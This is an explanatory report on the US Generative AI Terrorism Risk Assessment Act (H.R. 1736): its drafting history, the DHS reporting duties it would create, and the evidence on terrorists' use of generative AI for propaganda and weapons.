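# The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736)

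## Where the bill came from

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) is a US bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report every year on how terrorists use generative AI. August Pfluger, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced it on 27 February 2025. The House of Representatives passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day. As of early September 2026, the bill tracker LegiScan listed no further action in *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). Senator Rick Scott introduced a companion bill, one with the same or nearly the same text, in the Senate in June 2026, according to his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

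The bill would create a reporting requirement, in which Congress orders an agency to study a subject and report to certain committees by a fixed date. The committees then decide what, if anything, to do about the findings. The bill would impose no new duties on AI companies. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the version that came out of committee to cost less than $500,000 over 2026–2030, mostly for preparing the reports. The House Homeland Security Committee printed that estimate in *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), its formal report on the bill.

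Generative AI models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, produce new text, images, audio or video that resemble their training data. The committee contrasted them with older AI systems, which mainly sort and analyze data. The bill defines generative AI by what a model does, regardless of who makes it or how people get it, so it would cover a model running on someone's own laptop as well as a commercial chatbot.

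DHS would have to examine the use of generative AI to spread extremist messages and recruit people to violence, and to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In preparing its reports, the department would consult the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. It would also draw on fusion centers, which are state or big-city offices where federal, state and local agencies share threat information.

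Pfluger and the committee were mainly concerned with foreign terrorist organizations, a legal designation that the State Department gives to groups under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Designated groups include ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hamas and Hezbollah.

### The sponsor and the New Orleans attack

Pfluger, a former fighter pilot who flew against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, chairs the House Subcommittee on Counterterrorism and Intelligence, the Homeland Security Committee panel that first received the bill. In September 2026 he introduced another AI bill, the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which San Angelo LIVE! described in *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). That bill deals with attacks on AI systems rather than terrorists' use of them, the subject of H.R. 1736. DHS would run two prize competitions for researchers,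 one on making AI decisions more transparent and predictable and one on making AI systems harder to manipulate, with $10 million over five years.

H.R. 1736 came eight weeks after an attack in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, in which Shamsud-Din Jabbar killed 14 people. Pfluger cited the attack when he announced the bill, saying that Jabbar's radicalization "illustrated the deadly impact of terrorist propaganda" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairman Pfluger Announces Legislation, Hearing to Tackle Terror Threats*, 2025). Neither he nor the committee claimed that Jabbar had used AI or that AI had produced the propaganda. The FBI had told the committee that ISIS inspired Jabbar, who pledged allegiance to its ideology in videos he posted just before the attack. The bureau had found no evidence that ISIS or any other foreign actor directed him.

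The New Orleans attack is therefore only an indirect motive for the bill. The attacker was radicalized online and killed people on American soil, and the committee later argued in a report that generative AI lets terrorist groups automate and amplify their propaganda. Someone who accepts both points has a reason to want the study, but the attack itself is not evidence about AI. The only concrete event involving AI that the committee cited in its announcement was a workshop on AI skills that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda had launched in 2024.

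The committee's other work at the time also helps explain why the bill calls for DHS assessments. After the attack, the committee updated its running summary of terrorist threats, in which it counted more than 50 prosecuted cases of jihadist extremism in the United States between April 2021 and January 2025. In February, its Republican members introduced several bills calling for similar assessments. Morgan Luttrell of Texas proposed that DHS evaluate the threat from people in Syria with ties to terrorist groups. Pfluger proposed annual assessments of terrorists' use of foreign messaging apps and, at the end of the month, of their use of generative AI. He announced the AI bill together with a subcommittee hearing on online recruitment, set for 4 March.

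### Was there an earlier version?

H.R. 1736 was introduced in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, and seems to have had no version of its own in the 118th. Bills that have not become law lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and sponsors often reintroduce them in the next Congress under a new number.

The House Homeland Security Committee's wording suggests that H.R. 1736 had not been introduced in an earlier Congress. In its announcement of 28 February 2025, the committee wrote that Pfluger had "introduced" the AI bill that week, but that earlier in the month he had "reintroduced" the messaging-app bill, by then called the Countering Online Radicalization and Terrorism Act. The committee also named no predecessor in its formal report on H.R. 1736 that November. This omission would not settle the question alone. Comparing the texts explains the bill's origin better, because H.R.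 1736 is plainly an adaptation of the messaging-app bill, which did exist in the 118th Congress.

Pfluger and Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, introduced the messaging-app bill on 6 August 2024 as H.R. 9317. It was then called the *Counter Terrorgram Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a play on Telegram, one of the apps it listed. A draft of the *Counter Terrorgram Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), stamped 21 June 2024, already has the same title, reporting duties and list of apps. The model for the AI bill is thus at least eight months older than the AI bill.

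In 2024, the bill's sponsors were worried about foreign ownership and the reach of social media. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Address Terror Threats* (2024), Pfluger pointed to TikTok, Telegram and the October 2023 Hamas attack on Israel, and neither he nor Panetta mentioned AI. The committee added that Hamas's military wing had used foreign apps to call for more attacks, and that millions of TikTok users had viewed videos glorifying Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America."

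H.R. 9317 went to the Homeland Security Committee and then to the subcommittee that Pfluger chaired. *Counter Terrorgram Act of 2024* (2024), on the unofficial tracker The Lobby, lists no later action. The House Homeland Security Committee's official account of its work in that Congress, *Legislative and Oversight Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security* (2025), does not list the bill among enacted measures. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

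On 11 February 2025 Pfluger reintroduced the bill as H.R. 1212, with Panetta and two Republicans, Randy Weber of Texas and Gabe Evans of Colorado, as cosponsors. The new version, the U.S. Congress' *Countering Online Radicalization and Terrorism Act* (2025), has a new title and corrects the 2024 bill's definition of messaging "applications" as persons or entities that own or operate social media platforms. H.R. 1212 instead covers listed applications with some connection to a foreign adversary or a terrorist organization. Pfluger's statement supporting the bill, in the Office of Congressman August Pfluger's *Pfluger Reintroduces Bill to Protect Americans from Maligned Foreign Adversaries*, is almost word for word the one from August 2024.

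### From messaging apps to generative AI

H.R. 1736 was introduced sixteen days after H.R. 1212. In clause after clause, the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), as introduced, replaces "foreign cloud-based mobile or desktop messaging applications" with "generative artificial intelligence applications" and leaves the rest unchanged. All three bills contain the same typing error, requiring DHS to clear its reports with the department's "Office of for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties." The drafters seem to have worked from H.R. 1212 rather than the 2024 bill, H.R. 9317, which told the Secretary of Homeland Security to "annually brief" the committees on each yearly report. Both H.R. 1212 and H.R. 1736 omit the redundant "annually."

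| Provision | H.R. 1212 (messaging apps) | H.R. 1736 as introduced (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 180 days of enactment | Same |
| Later reports | Every year for five more years | Same |
| Analysis of incidents | In the first report only; use of apps to radicalize and recruit | In every report, for the previous calendar year; use or attempted use of AI for extremist messaging and recruitment, or for CBRN weapons |
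| Money | Payment features of the apps and how they help fund terrorist groups | No equivalent |
| Recommendations | Measures to address the threat | Measures to counter the threat |
| Review inside DHS | General counsel, privacy office and civil rights office | Same |
| Publication | Unclassified report on a public website; classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods | Same |
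| Briefing to Congress | Within 30 days of each report | Same |
| Committees receiving the report | Four: homeland security and intelligence in each chamber | Six: the same four, plus House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Fusion centers | DHS reviews what they gather, adds it to its own information as appropriate, and shares information back | Same |
| Technology covered | Listed apps with ties to a foreign adversary or terrorist group; DHS may add others | A class of AI models, with no company, product or country named |

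Both bills call for six reports, the first due about half a year after enactment. Both also open with a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion with no legal force. In H.R. 1212, it describes terrorists' "increasing utilization" of messaging apps such as Telegram as a national security threat whose challenges "are not well understood." H.R. 1736 has the same sentence with generative AI in place of the apps. Because the drafters adapted a claim about messaging apps, the sentence is weak evidence that terrorists' use of generative AI is growing. The annual reports could help to show whether it is.

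Most of the new material concerns the analysis of incidents. H.R. 1212 would require DHS to analyze past incidents only in its first report. H.R. 1736 would require an analysis every year, covering the previous calendar year, so Congress could compare one year with the next. It also covers attempts, which would presumably include a would-be attacker's request for help that a chatbot refused, or a propaganda video that nobody watched.

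H.R. 1736 covers CBRN weapons and the messaging-app bill does not, because the worry about generative AI is that it might give users knowledge they lack, while a messaging app carries what they already know. The two extra committees also fit the change of subject, since they handle commerce and technology in each chamber.

H.R. 1212 covers payment features, but the required contents of the H.R. 1736 assessments include nothing about money, although Pfluger's statement on introducing the bill named fundraising among the purposes for which terrorists use apps and AI. DHS could still discuss AI-assisted fundraising, but it would not have to. H.R. 1736 also drops H.R. 1212's list of named apps, which includes ByteDance's apps, Telegram, WeChat and RedNote, and with it the emphasis on foreign ownership. It applies to American and Chinese AI models on the same terms.

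Both bills, as introduced, define "terrorist organization" to include groups on the State Department's list and "any entity engaged in terrorism," as the Homeland Security Act of 2002 defines terrorism. That would cover groups without a foreign designation, but it is less clear that "entity" would cover a person acting alone. The FBI said Jabbar acted alone, so the attack Pfluger cited might have fallen outside the bill's analysis of incidents even if Jabbar had used AI. The House committee later closed that gap by adding individuals to the clause.

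H.R. 1736 has advanced further than H.R. 1212, the messaging-app bill, even though only H.R. 1212 started with a Democrat among its cosponsors. Pfluger's two original cosponsors on H.R. 1736, Evans and Michael Guest of Mississippi, are both Republicans. Pfluger's subcommittee sent the AI bill on to the full committee within a month of its introduction. The messaging-app bill was referred to the same subcommittee on 11 February 2025, and Open States' *Countering Online Radicalization and Terrorism Act* (2025), which takes its data from Congress's own website, lists no votes on it and no later action. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *Countering Online Radicalization and Terrorism Act* (2025), an unofficial tracker page, still gave that referral as the latest action and listed six cosponsors.

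## What the bill would require of Homeland Security

The House passed a different text from the one Pfluger introduced. At the Homeland Security Committee's meeting in September 2025, he offered a substitute amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text. The committee adopted it, and the House approved it in November without further changes. That version, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), would require DHS to collect and pass on information about terrorists' use of generative AI, with no end date, and to write six annual assessments.

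### How the work would run

DHS would exchange information with fusion centers, as in the introduced text. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the other intelligence agencies would have to share information with DHS. The Secretary of Homeland Security could extend that duty to any other relevant federal agency.

The bill would not require fusion centers to share information with DHS and relies on what they already send. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 1736, Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), noted that DHS already receives and circulates their information, and it found that the bill would impose no mandate on state or local governments. AI companies would not have to share anything either, which could leave gaps in what DHS knows about failed attempts. When a chatbot refuses to help someone with a weapon, the company that runs it may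 hold the only record. DHS would learn of the attempt only if the company volunteered that record or investigators obtained it.

The Secretary would prepare the assessment "in consultation with" the Director of National Intelligence, who could not veto it. DHS could reuse its earlier reports. The bill defines generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content. This definition would exclude a drone that used AI only to recognize targets.

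In each assessment, DHS would have to analyze the previous year's incidents in which a foreign terrorist organization or an individual used, or tried to use, generative AI for extremist messaging and recruitment or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also have to recommend measures to counter the threats from those groups and individuals. The bill doesn't specify what kind of measures, so the department could propose anything from police training to new legislation, but nobody would be required to act on the recommendations.

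DHS would submit the assessment to Congress in unclassified form and could add a classified annex. It would post the unclassified part on a public website, though the bill sets no date for this. That part could not contain anything exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act or anything marked "For Official Use Only," a label for unclassified information that agencies keep from general release.

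Within 30 days of submitting each assessment, the Secretary would brief the six committees that receive it. In consultation with the Secretary, any committee could have the head of another agency join the briefing.

### A worked timetable

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, DHS would have to submit its first assessment, covering incidents in 2026, by 31 December 2027 and brief the committees by 30 January 2028 at the latest. Five more assessments would follow annually, with the last due by 31 December 2032 and covering 2031.

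It could therefore take almost two years for an incident in January 2026 to appear in an assessment. The model involved might well be out of use by the time Congress read about it. Pfluger told the committee that new models were coming online "more and more frequently."

DHS could report before the deadline. If it reported late, it might skip a year, because the analysis covers the "immediately preceding" calendar year. If the first assessment slipped from December 2027 to January 2028, DHS could interpret that phrase as 2027 and leave out 2026.

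The bill as introduced allowed 180 days for the first assessment, instead of a year. With the same date of enactment, the assessment would have been due by 29 June 2027 and would have covered the same incidents.

### What the substitute changed

Pfluger's draft, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), is dated 27 August 2025, a week before the committee met. It kept the two incident categories and the six assessments but changed much of the text around them.

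| Provision | Introduced text, February 2025 | House-passed text, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Whose use of AI | Designated foreign groups and "any entity engaged in terrorism" | Designated foreign groups and any "individual" |
| Technology | "Generative artificial intelligence applications" | "Generative artificial intelligence" |
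| Legal and privacy review | By the general counsel, Privacy Office and civil rights office, before release | A general duty of the Secretary, with no office named |
| Classified annex | Only to protect intelligence sources and methods | No stated limit |
| Public version | The unclassified part | The unclassified part, without For Official Use Only material or anything exempt from disclosure |
| Other agencies | DHS consults the Director of National Intelligence | Same, and federal agencies must share information with DHS |

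Rep. August Pfluger gave two reasons for the substitute in his office's *Rep. Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Advanced by House Committee*. He said it would let DHS study generative AI inside systems other than applications like ChatGPT. He said it would also give DHS a full year to prepare the report with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so that the two could share staff and resources.

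The substitute allows more time, but the added flexibility is harder to find in its text. The introduced bill defined "generative artificial intelligence applications" as a class of models, and the substitute uses exactly the same words to define "generative artificial intelligence." Dropping "applications" removed a word that might have made readers think only of consumer apps, but it did not widen the definition.

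Pfluger did not explain the other changes in those remarks, and two of them together could leave less information in the public version. Under the introduced text, DHS could use a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods, so everything else had to go in the part it would publish. The substitute removes that limit and bars For Official Use Only material from the public part.

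DHS applies the label "For Official Use Only" loosely. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, submitted testimony for a December 2025 House hearing, *Annual Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* (2025), with the label on its cover, and the committee posted it on its public website. If officials marked a draft AI assessment the same way, they would have to remove either the label or the material before publishing, and the bill doesn't specify which.

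### Which incidents would count?

The bill does not define "individual" or require the person to have any tie to a foreign group. It therefore appears to cover a lone attacker in the United States, whatever the attacker's ideology.

The introduced text covered groups without a foreign designation through the phrase "any entity engaged in terrorism," which the substitute dropped. For example, DHS could still report on members of a domestic neo-Nazi network as individuals, but it would not have to examine what they did together, such as running a shared propaganda channel.

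The bill's definition of foreign terrorist groups contains a drafting error. The heading reads "Foreign terrorist organization," but the text beneath it defines "terrorist organization," while the clause on incidents uses the longer term. The intended meaning is clear enough, and the Senate could correct the error with a one-word change. The bill takes its definition of "terrorism" from the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

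The bigger gaps are in the incident categories, which would not require DHS to analyze a case in which someone used a chatbot to choose a target, plan a shooting or build a conventional bomb. The bill has no category for the use of AI to "plot attacks," although Dan Goldman, the New York Democrat who managed his party's time in the House debate, told members that it covered such use.

The bill also does not list hacking or fundraising. The House committee linked fundraising to terrorists' use of AI while promoting the bill in *Chairman Pfluger's 'GenAI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act' in Newsweek* (2025).

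DHS could choose to cover any of these subjects. They all fit the general topic of terrorism threats from generative AI, and the bill lists what each assessment must include without forbidding anything else. But Congress could count on yearly coverage only of messaging, recruitment and CBRN weapons. Even for those topics, comparing assessments from year to year might be difficult because the bill does not define an "incident," which could be anything from one refused chatbot question to a campaign of several thousand posts.

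### Money and staff

The bill provides no funding, so DHS would have to pay for the work from its ordinary budget. Based on the cost of similar work, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost less than $500,000 over 2026–2030, with the fusion-center duties adding almost nothing. It also found that the bill would impose no mandates on the private sector.

A sum this small would pay for some staff time, and the quality of the assessments would depend on the analysts DHS already has. The bill does not assign the work to a particular office. The obvious candidate is the Office of Intelligence and Analysis, the department's main intelligence unit, which also helps manage the fusion centers.

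That office shrank by about half in 2025, from around 1,000 employees early in the year. Government Executive (2025) reported in July that DHS planned to keep only 275, about 80 of them at fusion centers. DHS suspended the plan within days, after law enforcement and Jewish organizations objected, but continued to shed staff more gradually. By November the office had about 500 people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Congress weighed measure to curtail scope of DHS intelligence office* (2025).

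The office's future role is also uncertain. President Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would fold it into DHS headquarters, which needs congressional approval. Government Executive's *DHS to fold intelligence office into headquarters under Trump's 2027 budget plan* (2026) reported that the wider consolidation would save about $53 million. Defense One's *DHS intelligence revamp would keep it answerable to nation's top spy* (2026) cited an administration official as saying that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would still oversee the unit. In 2025, the House Intelligence Committee privately considered a measure that would have gone further by barring the office from gathering and analyzing intelligence. The office could then have compiled other agencies' findings for an AI assessment but could not have produced its own.

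The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also has fewer staff to lend. In July 2026 the acting intelligence chief announced that the office would cut its staff by 30% (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). This weakens one of Pfluger's arguments for the longer deadline, that the two agencies could share staff.

Five hundred people are still enough to write one short report a year, but the intelligence office might not give it much priority, because the office already needs new procedures to finish its required work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the office set up procedures to complete oversight work that law and policy already require, including an annual budget proposal. According to the GAO, DHS agreed with that recommendation and six others.

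A 2022 DHS oversight report found that the office had seen online threats before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol but did not share them in time to be useful. H.R. 1736 would depend on the same office to spot online activity and tell the fusion centers about it.

The department's civil rights office lost most of its capacity between the bill's introduction and the substitute. In March 2025, DHS began laying off staff at that office and two immigration ombudsman offices, and said that such offices "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations," according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*. After immigrants' rights groups sued, the administration told a federal court in May that it would rebuild the three offices with a fraction of their former staff, Bloomberg Government reported in *Homeland Oversight Teams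 to Return With Tiny Staff in Trump Plan* (2025). DHS went ahead with the layoffs while posting notices that each office "continues to exist," Government Executive (2025) reported.

Three months later, Pfluger's substitute removed the introduced bill's requirement that the Secretary ask the civil rights office to review the assessments. The committee did not give a reason in its report, and the change may have been unrelated to the layoffs. The Secretary could still choose to ask the office to review a draft.

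### Overlap with existing reports

DHS's annual public report, the Homeland Threat Assessment, has already covered generative AI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the 2025 edition predicted that hackers would use the technology to improve their malware and their methods of deceiving people, and warned about synthetic media. That edition covered threats of every kind, and terrorists' use of AI was at most a small part of it.

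As of March 2026, DHS had not published a new edition of its threat report since 2024, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). In *Leaked Doc*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein described a draft of the 2026 edition that DHS had marked For Official Use Only and not released. DHS had also issued no public terrorism alerts since June 2025, and that alert expired in September 2025.

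These lapses are a fair reason to put a reporting duty into law, since a department can more easily drop a report that Congress has not ordered. They also suggest that DHS might publish late or say little, and H.R. 1736 contains no penalty for a missed deadline.

Other agencies cover parts of the subject. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has separate sections on terrorism, AI and weapons of mass destruction. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team, a group of federal, state and local officials that includes DHS and FBI staff, published *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability* in June 2026. The guide advises public safety agencies and companies on terrorists' use of generative AI for fraud, which H.R. 1736 would not require DHS to examine.

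The House committee made a finding, which House rules call for, that the bill would not create a program "known to be duplicative" of another federal program. This does not settle whether the reports would overlap with existing ones. Some overlap seems likely, and the bill allows for it by letting DHS draw on its existing work. The bill would add a regular analysis of the past year's incidents, devoted solely to terrorism and generative AI.

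### Fusion centers and civil liberties

Democrats have accused the intelligence office that works with the fusion centers of exceeding its domestic surveillance powers and protecting civil liberties poorly, especially during the racial justice protests of 2020. They were criticizing the office in general, not H.R. 1736 or the fusion centers themselves.

DHS and fusion centers would exchange information about individuals who use AI to spread extremist messages, and some extremist messages are lawful speech in the United States. The bill limits the exchange to "terrorism threats," but DHS or a fusion center would have to decide which messages qualify. Under the House-passed text, the Secretary alone would be responsible for protecting privacy and civil liberties in the assessments that followed.

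Law enforcement groups defend the exchange as necessary for public safety. In a 2025 letter to Congress quoted by CBS News, the National Sheriffs' Association called the intelligence office "a critical partner" of many fusion centers in detecting organized crime and domestic extremism. Four other groups, including the National Fusion Center Association, warned Noem against cutting the office (Barr, 2025, *Law enforcement groups sound alarm over potential DHS intel rollback*). These groups were arguing about staff cuts, so their case is that the exchange is useful, which does not answer the complaint about surveillance. A more direct reply is that the bill gives fusion centers no new power to collect information, and DHS already trades information with them.

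## The evidence that terrorists use generative AI

ISIS supporters have been making propaganda with generative AI since at least early 2024, and researchers have described some of it in detail. There is much less evidence that this material recruits anyone. The bill's backers have offered no example of terrorists using generative AI for CBRN weapons.

### The workshop and the news anchors

The AI workshop that Pfluger and the House Homeland Security Committee cite dates from early 2024, a year before the bill. The committee correctly wrote in February 2025 that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda had launched the workshop "just last year." In September, a Newsweek article that the committee reposted had Pfluger citing it as an event from "earlier this year." That cannot be correct, because *AI-powered terrorism* (Elnaggar, 2024) had already described the workshop in July 2024.

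Elnaggar dated the announcement to 9 February 2024 and named the organizer as the Islamic Media Cooperation Council, which had launched five months earlier to improve jihadist media. ADF (2026), a military magazine on African security, also dates it to that month. A group that trains people to use AI presumably intends to use it, but neither Pfluger nor the committee has cited anything the participants later made.

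Four days after ISIS attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, a 92-second video from ISIS supporters began circulating on a private platform linked to the group. A news anchor in a helmet and fatigues described the attack as part of "the normal context of the raging war" between ISIS and its enemies. The anchor was generated by AI, and the video was part of a series called News Harvest, according to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024). The newspaper got the videos from SITE Intelligence Group, a company that tracks extremists online.

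Accounts differ on who made the video. Elnaggar attributed the broadcast to an ISIS media platform, but the Post attributed the anchor to supporters. RNZ (2024) reported that Federico Borgonovo, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, traced the video to one supporter, who had combined statements and bulletins from ISIS's official news outlet. Borgonovo (2024) wrote in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* that supporters had shared AI propaganda before, but researchers had never found any inside ISIS's own private channels until this video appeared there.

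Sources also disagree about who produced a 2023 guide to using generative AI securely. The Soufan Center's *Terrorist Groups Looking to AI to Enhance Propaganda and Recruitment Efforts* (2024) credits it to ISIS. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, credits it to a media outlet run by ISIS supporters with no official standing. GNET does attribute one early effort to a branch of ISIS itself, the Afghanistan-based Khorasan province, which it says issued AI-powered courses for propagandists in 2023.

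More newscasts followed in several languages, according to VOA. Thakkar and Speckhard's *Caliphate AI* says that AI was letting supporters spread propaganda more efficiently and at lower cost. Some ISIS supporters objected on religious grounds, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *ISKP*. They argued that Islam forbids animations of humans, and that AI voices were also unacceptable because developers had trained them partly on the "voices of disbelievers." They urged a user called Hisad, who posted AI newscasts, to read the news aloud over an animated flag instead, but Hisad kept posting AI newscasts.

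### "On a massive scale"

The committee's broadest claim, in its report on the bill, was that ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah and Hamas use generative AI to "automate and amplify propaganda on a massive scale." It gave no source, example or figure. The only hearing it listed as having informed the bill was in March 2025, and no witness there connected Hezbollah or Hamas with AI.

Outside research that covers Hamas includes *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024), which examined the use of generative AI by Hamas, al-Qaeda and ISIS. Siegel called the study a preliminary exploration. The workshop and the newscasts show that people linked to two of the four groups were using AI or learning to use it, but they don't show automated propaganda on a massive scale.

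The bill itself is more careful and calls the challenges "not well understood." A later letter on AI and terrorism, which Capitol Releases published along with a description of Pfluger's bill, uses the same phrase.

### The March 2025 hearing

Pfluger told Newsweek that terrorist groups "do in fact produce highly convincing propaganda videos using GenAI," and the article presented this as a finding of his subcommittee's hearing on 4 March 2025. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Digital Battlefield* (2025), contains no such finding, and no witness named a video that a terrorist group or its supporters had made with AI. The hearing took place five days after Pfluger introduced the bill, so it cannot have been the original reason for the bill.

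Pfluger listed generative AI among the hearing's subjects when he opened the hearing, but did not come back to it. His prepared remarks, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Pfluger Delivers Opening Statement in Hearing* (2025), do not mention AI. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not mention AI in his opening statement either. He talked about ISIS, white supremacist violence, and what social media and gaming companies should remove.

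Daveed Gartenstein-Ross of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies gave the strongest warning. His written testimony was about attackers who mix several ideologies and did not discuss AI, but he spent most of his spoken statement on it. He said he had predicted in 2018 that terrorists would use AI, and that now "it's happening." He described things the tools can do, such as personalizing propaganda, faking recruitment videos and coaching someone through an attack plan, but did not name a group that had done any of them.

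Gartenstein-Ross also argued that users can easily get around chatbots' safeguards and that terrorists could turn to models with fewer of them, such as China's DeepSeek. He supported Pfluger's bill but seems to have confused it with the messaging-app bill. He told members that it would have DHS assess terrorists' use of "encrypted, cloud-based communication platforms."

Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, who maps ISIS activity worldwide, was more cautious, writing that there had "not been much evidence" of jihadists using generative AI for deadly purposes. Followers mainly used it to make graphics they would once have made in Photoshop. He thought even this mattered somewhat, because people without design skills could now make propaganda and become more involved in the ideology. ISIS supporters had started discussing DeepSeek a few weeks before the hearing, but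 Zelin thought it was too soon to know what would come of it.

Zelin gave figures for other technologies but not for AI. He counted 36 arrest cases worldwide since 2015 that involved jihadists' use of cryptocurrency, 13 of them in 2024. He also counted 15 cases since 2023 in which the person arrested had some involvement with ISIS propaganda on TikTok.

Kurt Braddock of American University mentioned generative AI in one sentence of his written testimony. He recommended showing people weakened versions of extremist messages, with counterarguments, before they encounter the real ones. He wrote that this would be especially useful against AI-made propaganda because untrained people find it hard to identify. In answer to a question, he said that humans still judge ambiguous extremist posts better than AI does. Daniel Flesch of the Heritage Foundation testified about Hamas and American campuses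 and did not mention AI.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked about deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people or events. Gartenstein-Ross answered that Congress should act against those meant to incite immediate violence. He cited deadly riots overseas over the desecration of Korans as a comparison but did not describe a terrorist deepfake.

### Does AI propaganda recruit anyone?

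Outside Congress, the organizations that monitor terrorists have mostly reported that terrorists are experimenting with generative AI. In November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found "little evidence" that extremists were systematically exploiting the technology, Elnaggar wrote. It expected them to use it for propaganda in the medium to long term. A month earlier, Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, had said the bureau had evidence that AI was being used to amplify terrorist propaganda.

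UN experts similarly reported in July 2025 that ISIS and its affiliates had "continued to experiment" with AI, mostly for radicalization and recruitment and to improve propaganda, according to the Newsweek article. One of their examples was al-Shabaab, a Somali group that had translated a series of messages with AI tools. Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, said terrorists were using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities." ADF reprinted his remark in February 2026.

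These are all findings about use. To learn whether AI brings in more recruits, researchers would need to compare people's responses to AI-made and human-made propaganda, or check how often AI material turns up in the histories of people who joined a group or attacked someone. Zelin's TikTok figures come from a rough version of the second method, but they show only that the people arrested had some contact with propaganda on the app, not that it radicalized them.

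There is good reason to doubt that more propaganda would produce many more recruits. ISIS members and supporters already translate its official output into more than a dozen languages. Zelin wrote that the group published in even more languages a decade ago, when it held the most territory and today's chatbots did not yet exist. He also noted that the New Orleans attack matched advice in an ISIS magazine from 2016. Braddock told the subcommittee that straightforward propaganda from well-defined groups plays only a limited role in radicalization to violence in the United States. He said that in most cases, people's own searches and platforms' recommendations lead them to material that fits their existing beliefs.

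The first News Harvest video appeared on a private server whose users were mostly ISIS supporters already. The video may have kept them interested, but the server was a poor place to find new supporters.

AI could still help recruiters evade content moderation. Technology companies share digital fingerprints of known terrorist files so that each platform can remove copies automatically. A supporter could avoid a match by using AI to generate a new version for every post. Zelin said that moderation was much worse in African and Central Asian languages than in Arabic and English, so AI translation might help terrorists most where moderation is worst. These effects are plausible, but the published evidence does not show that AI has increased recruitment.

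### CBRN weapons

Half of the analysis that the bill would require from DHS concerns terrorists' use of generative AI to pursue CBRN weapons. The committee offered no public evidence of such use before the House debate. None of the four witnesses in March 2025 discussed CBRN weapons, and the committee's report gives no example of terrorists using AI to pursue them.

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, reported that it had blocked scientists whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. Volz explained in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because research that leads to vaccines can also help make a pathogen more dangerous. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful.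 This case especially concerned Anthropic because the work seemed intended for a military research institute.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, went further than the company and called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers." Volz does not connect any of them to a terrorist group. They were also trained scientists, so their cases provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could make up for a novice's lack of training, which is the main worry about terrorists.

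Test results on that question go out of date quickly. Anthropic told Volz that its 2025 evaluations had found its older models unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Its current models can do more, so the company has tightened its restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports misuse of the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one case involving its Fable or Mythos models, which was illicit copying.

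A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer may leave no record with any company, so the lack of known terrorist cases is only partly reassuring.

A 2026 article in GNET's *Posts tagged with 'Artificial Intelligence'* argues that extremists have historically lacked the capability for mass-casualty attacks more than the motivation. If so, even modest help from AI could matter, and a government that waited for the first confirmed case before studying the risk would learn of the danger too late.

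### Conventional weapons and attackers who used chatbots

The clearest evidence that a designated terrorist group has used generative AI for weapons involves conventional weapons. Anthropic described six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The company did not name the Yemeni users, but Volz wrote that the context made clear they were the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement. The State Department designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organization in March 2025. GNET also identified the users as the Houthis in November 2026 and called the case a new pathway to missile proliferation.

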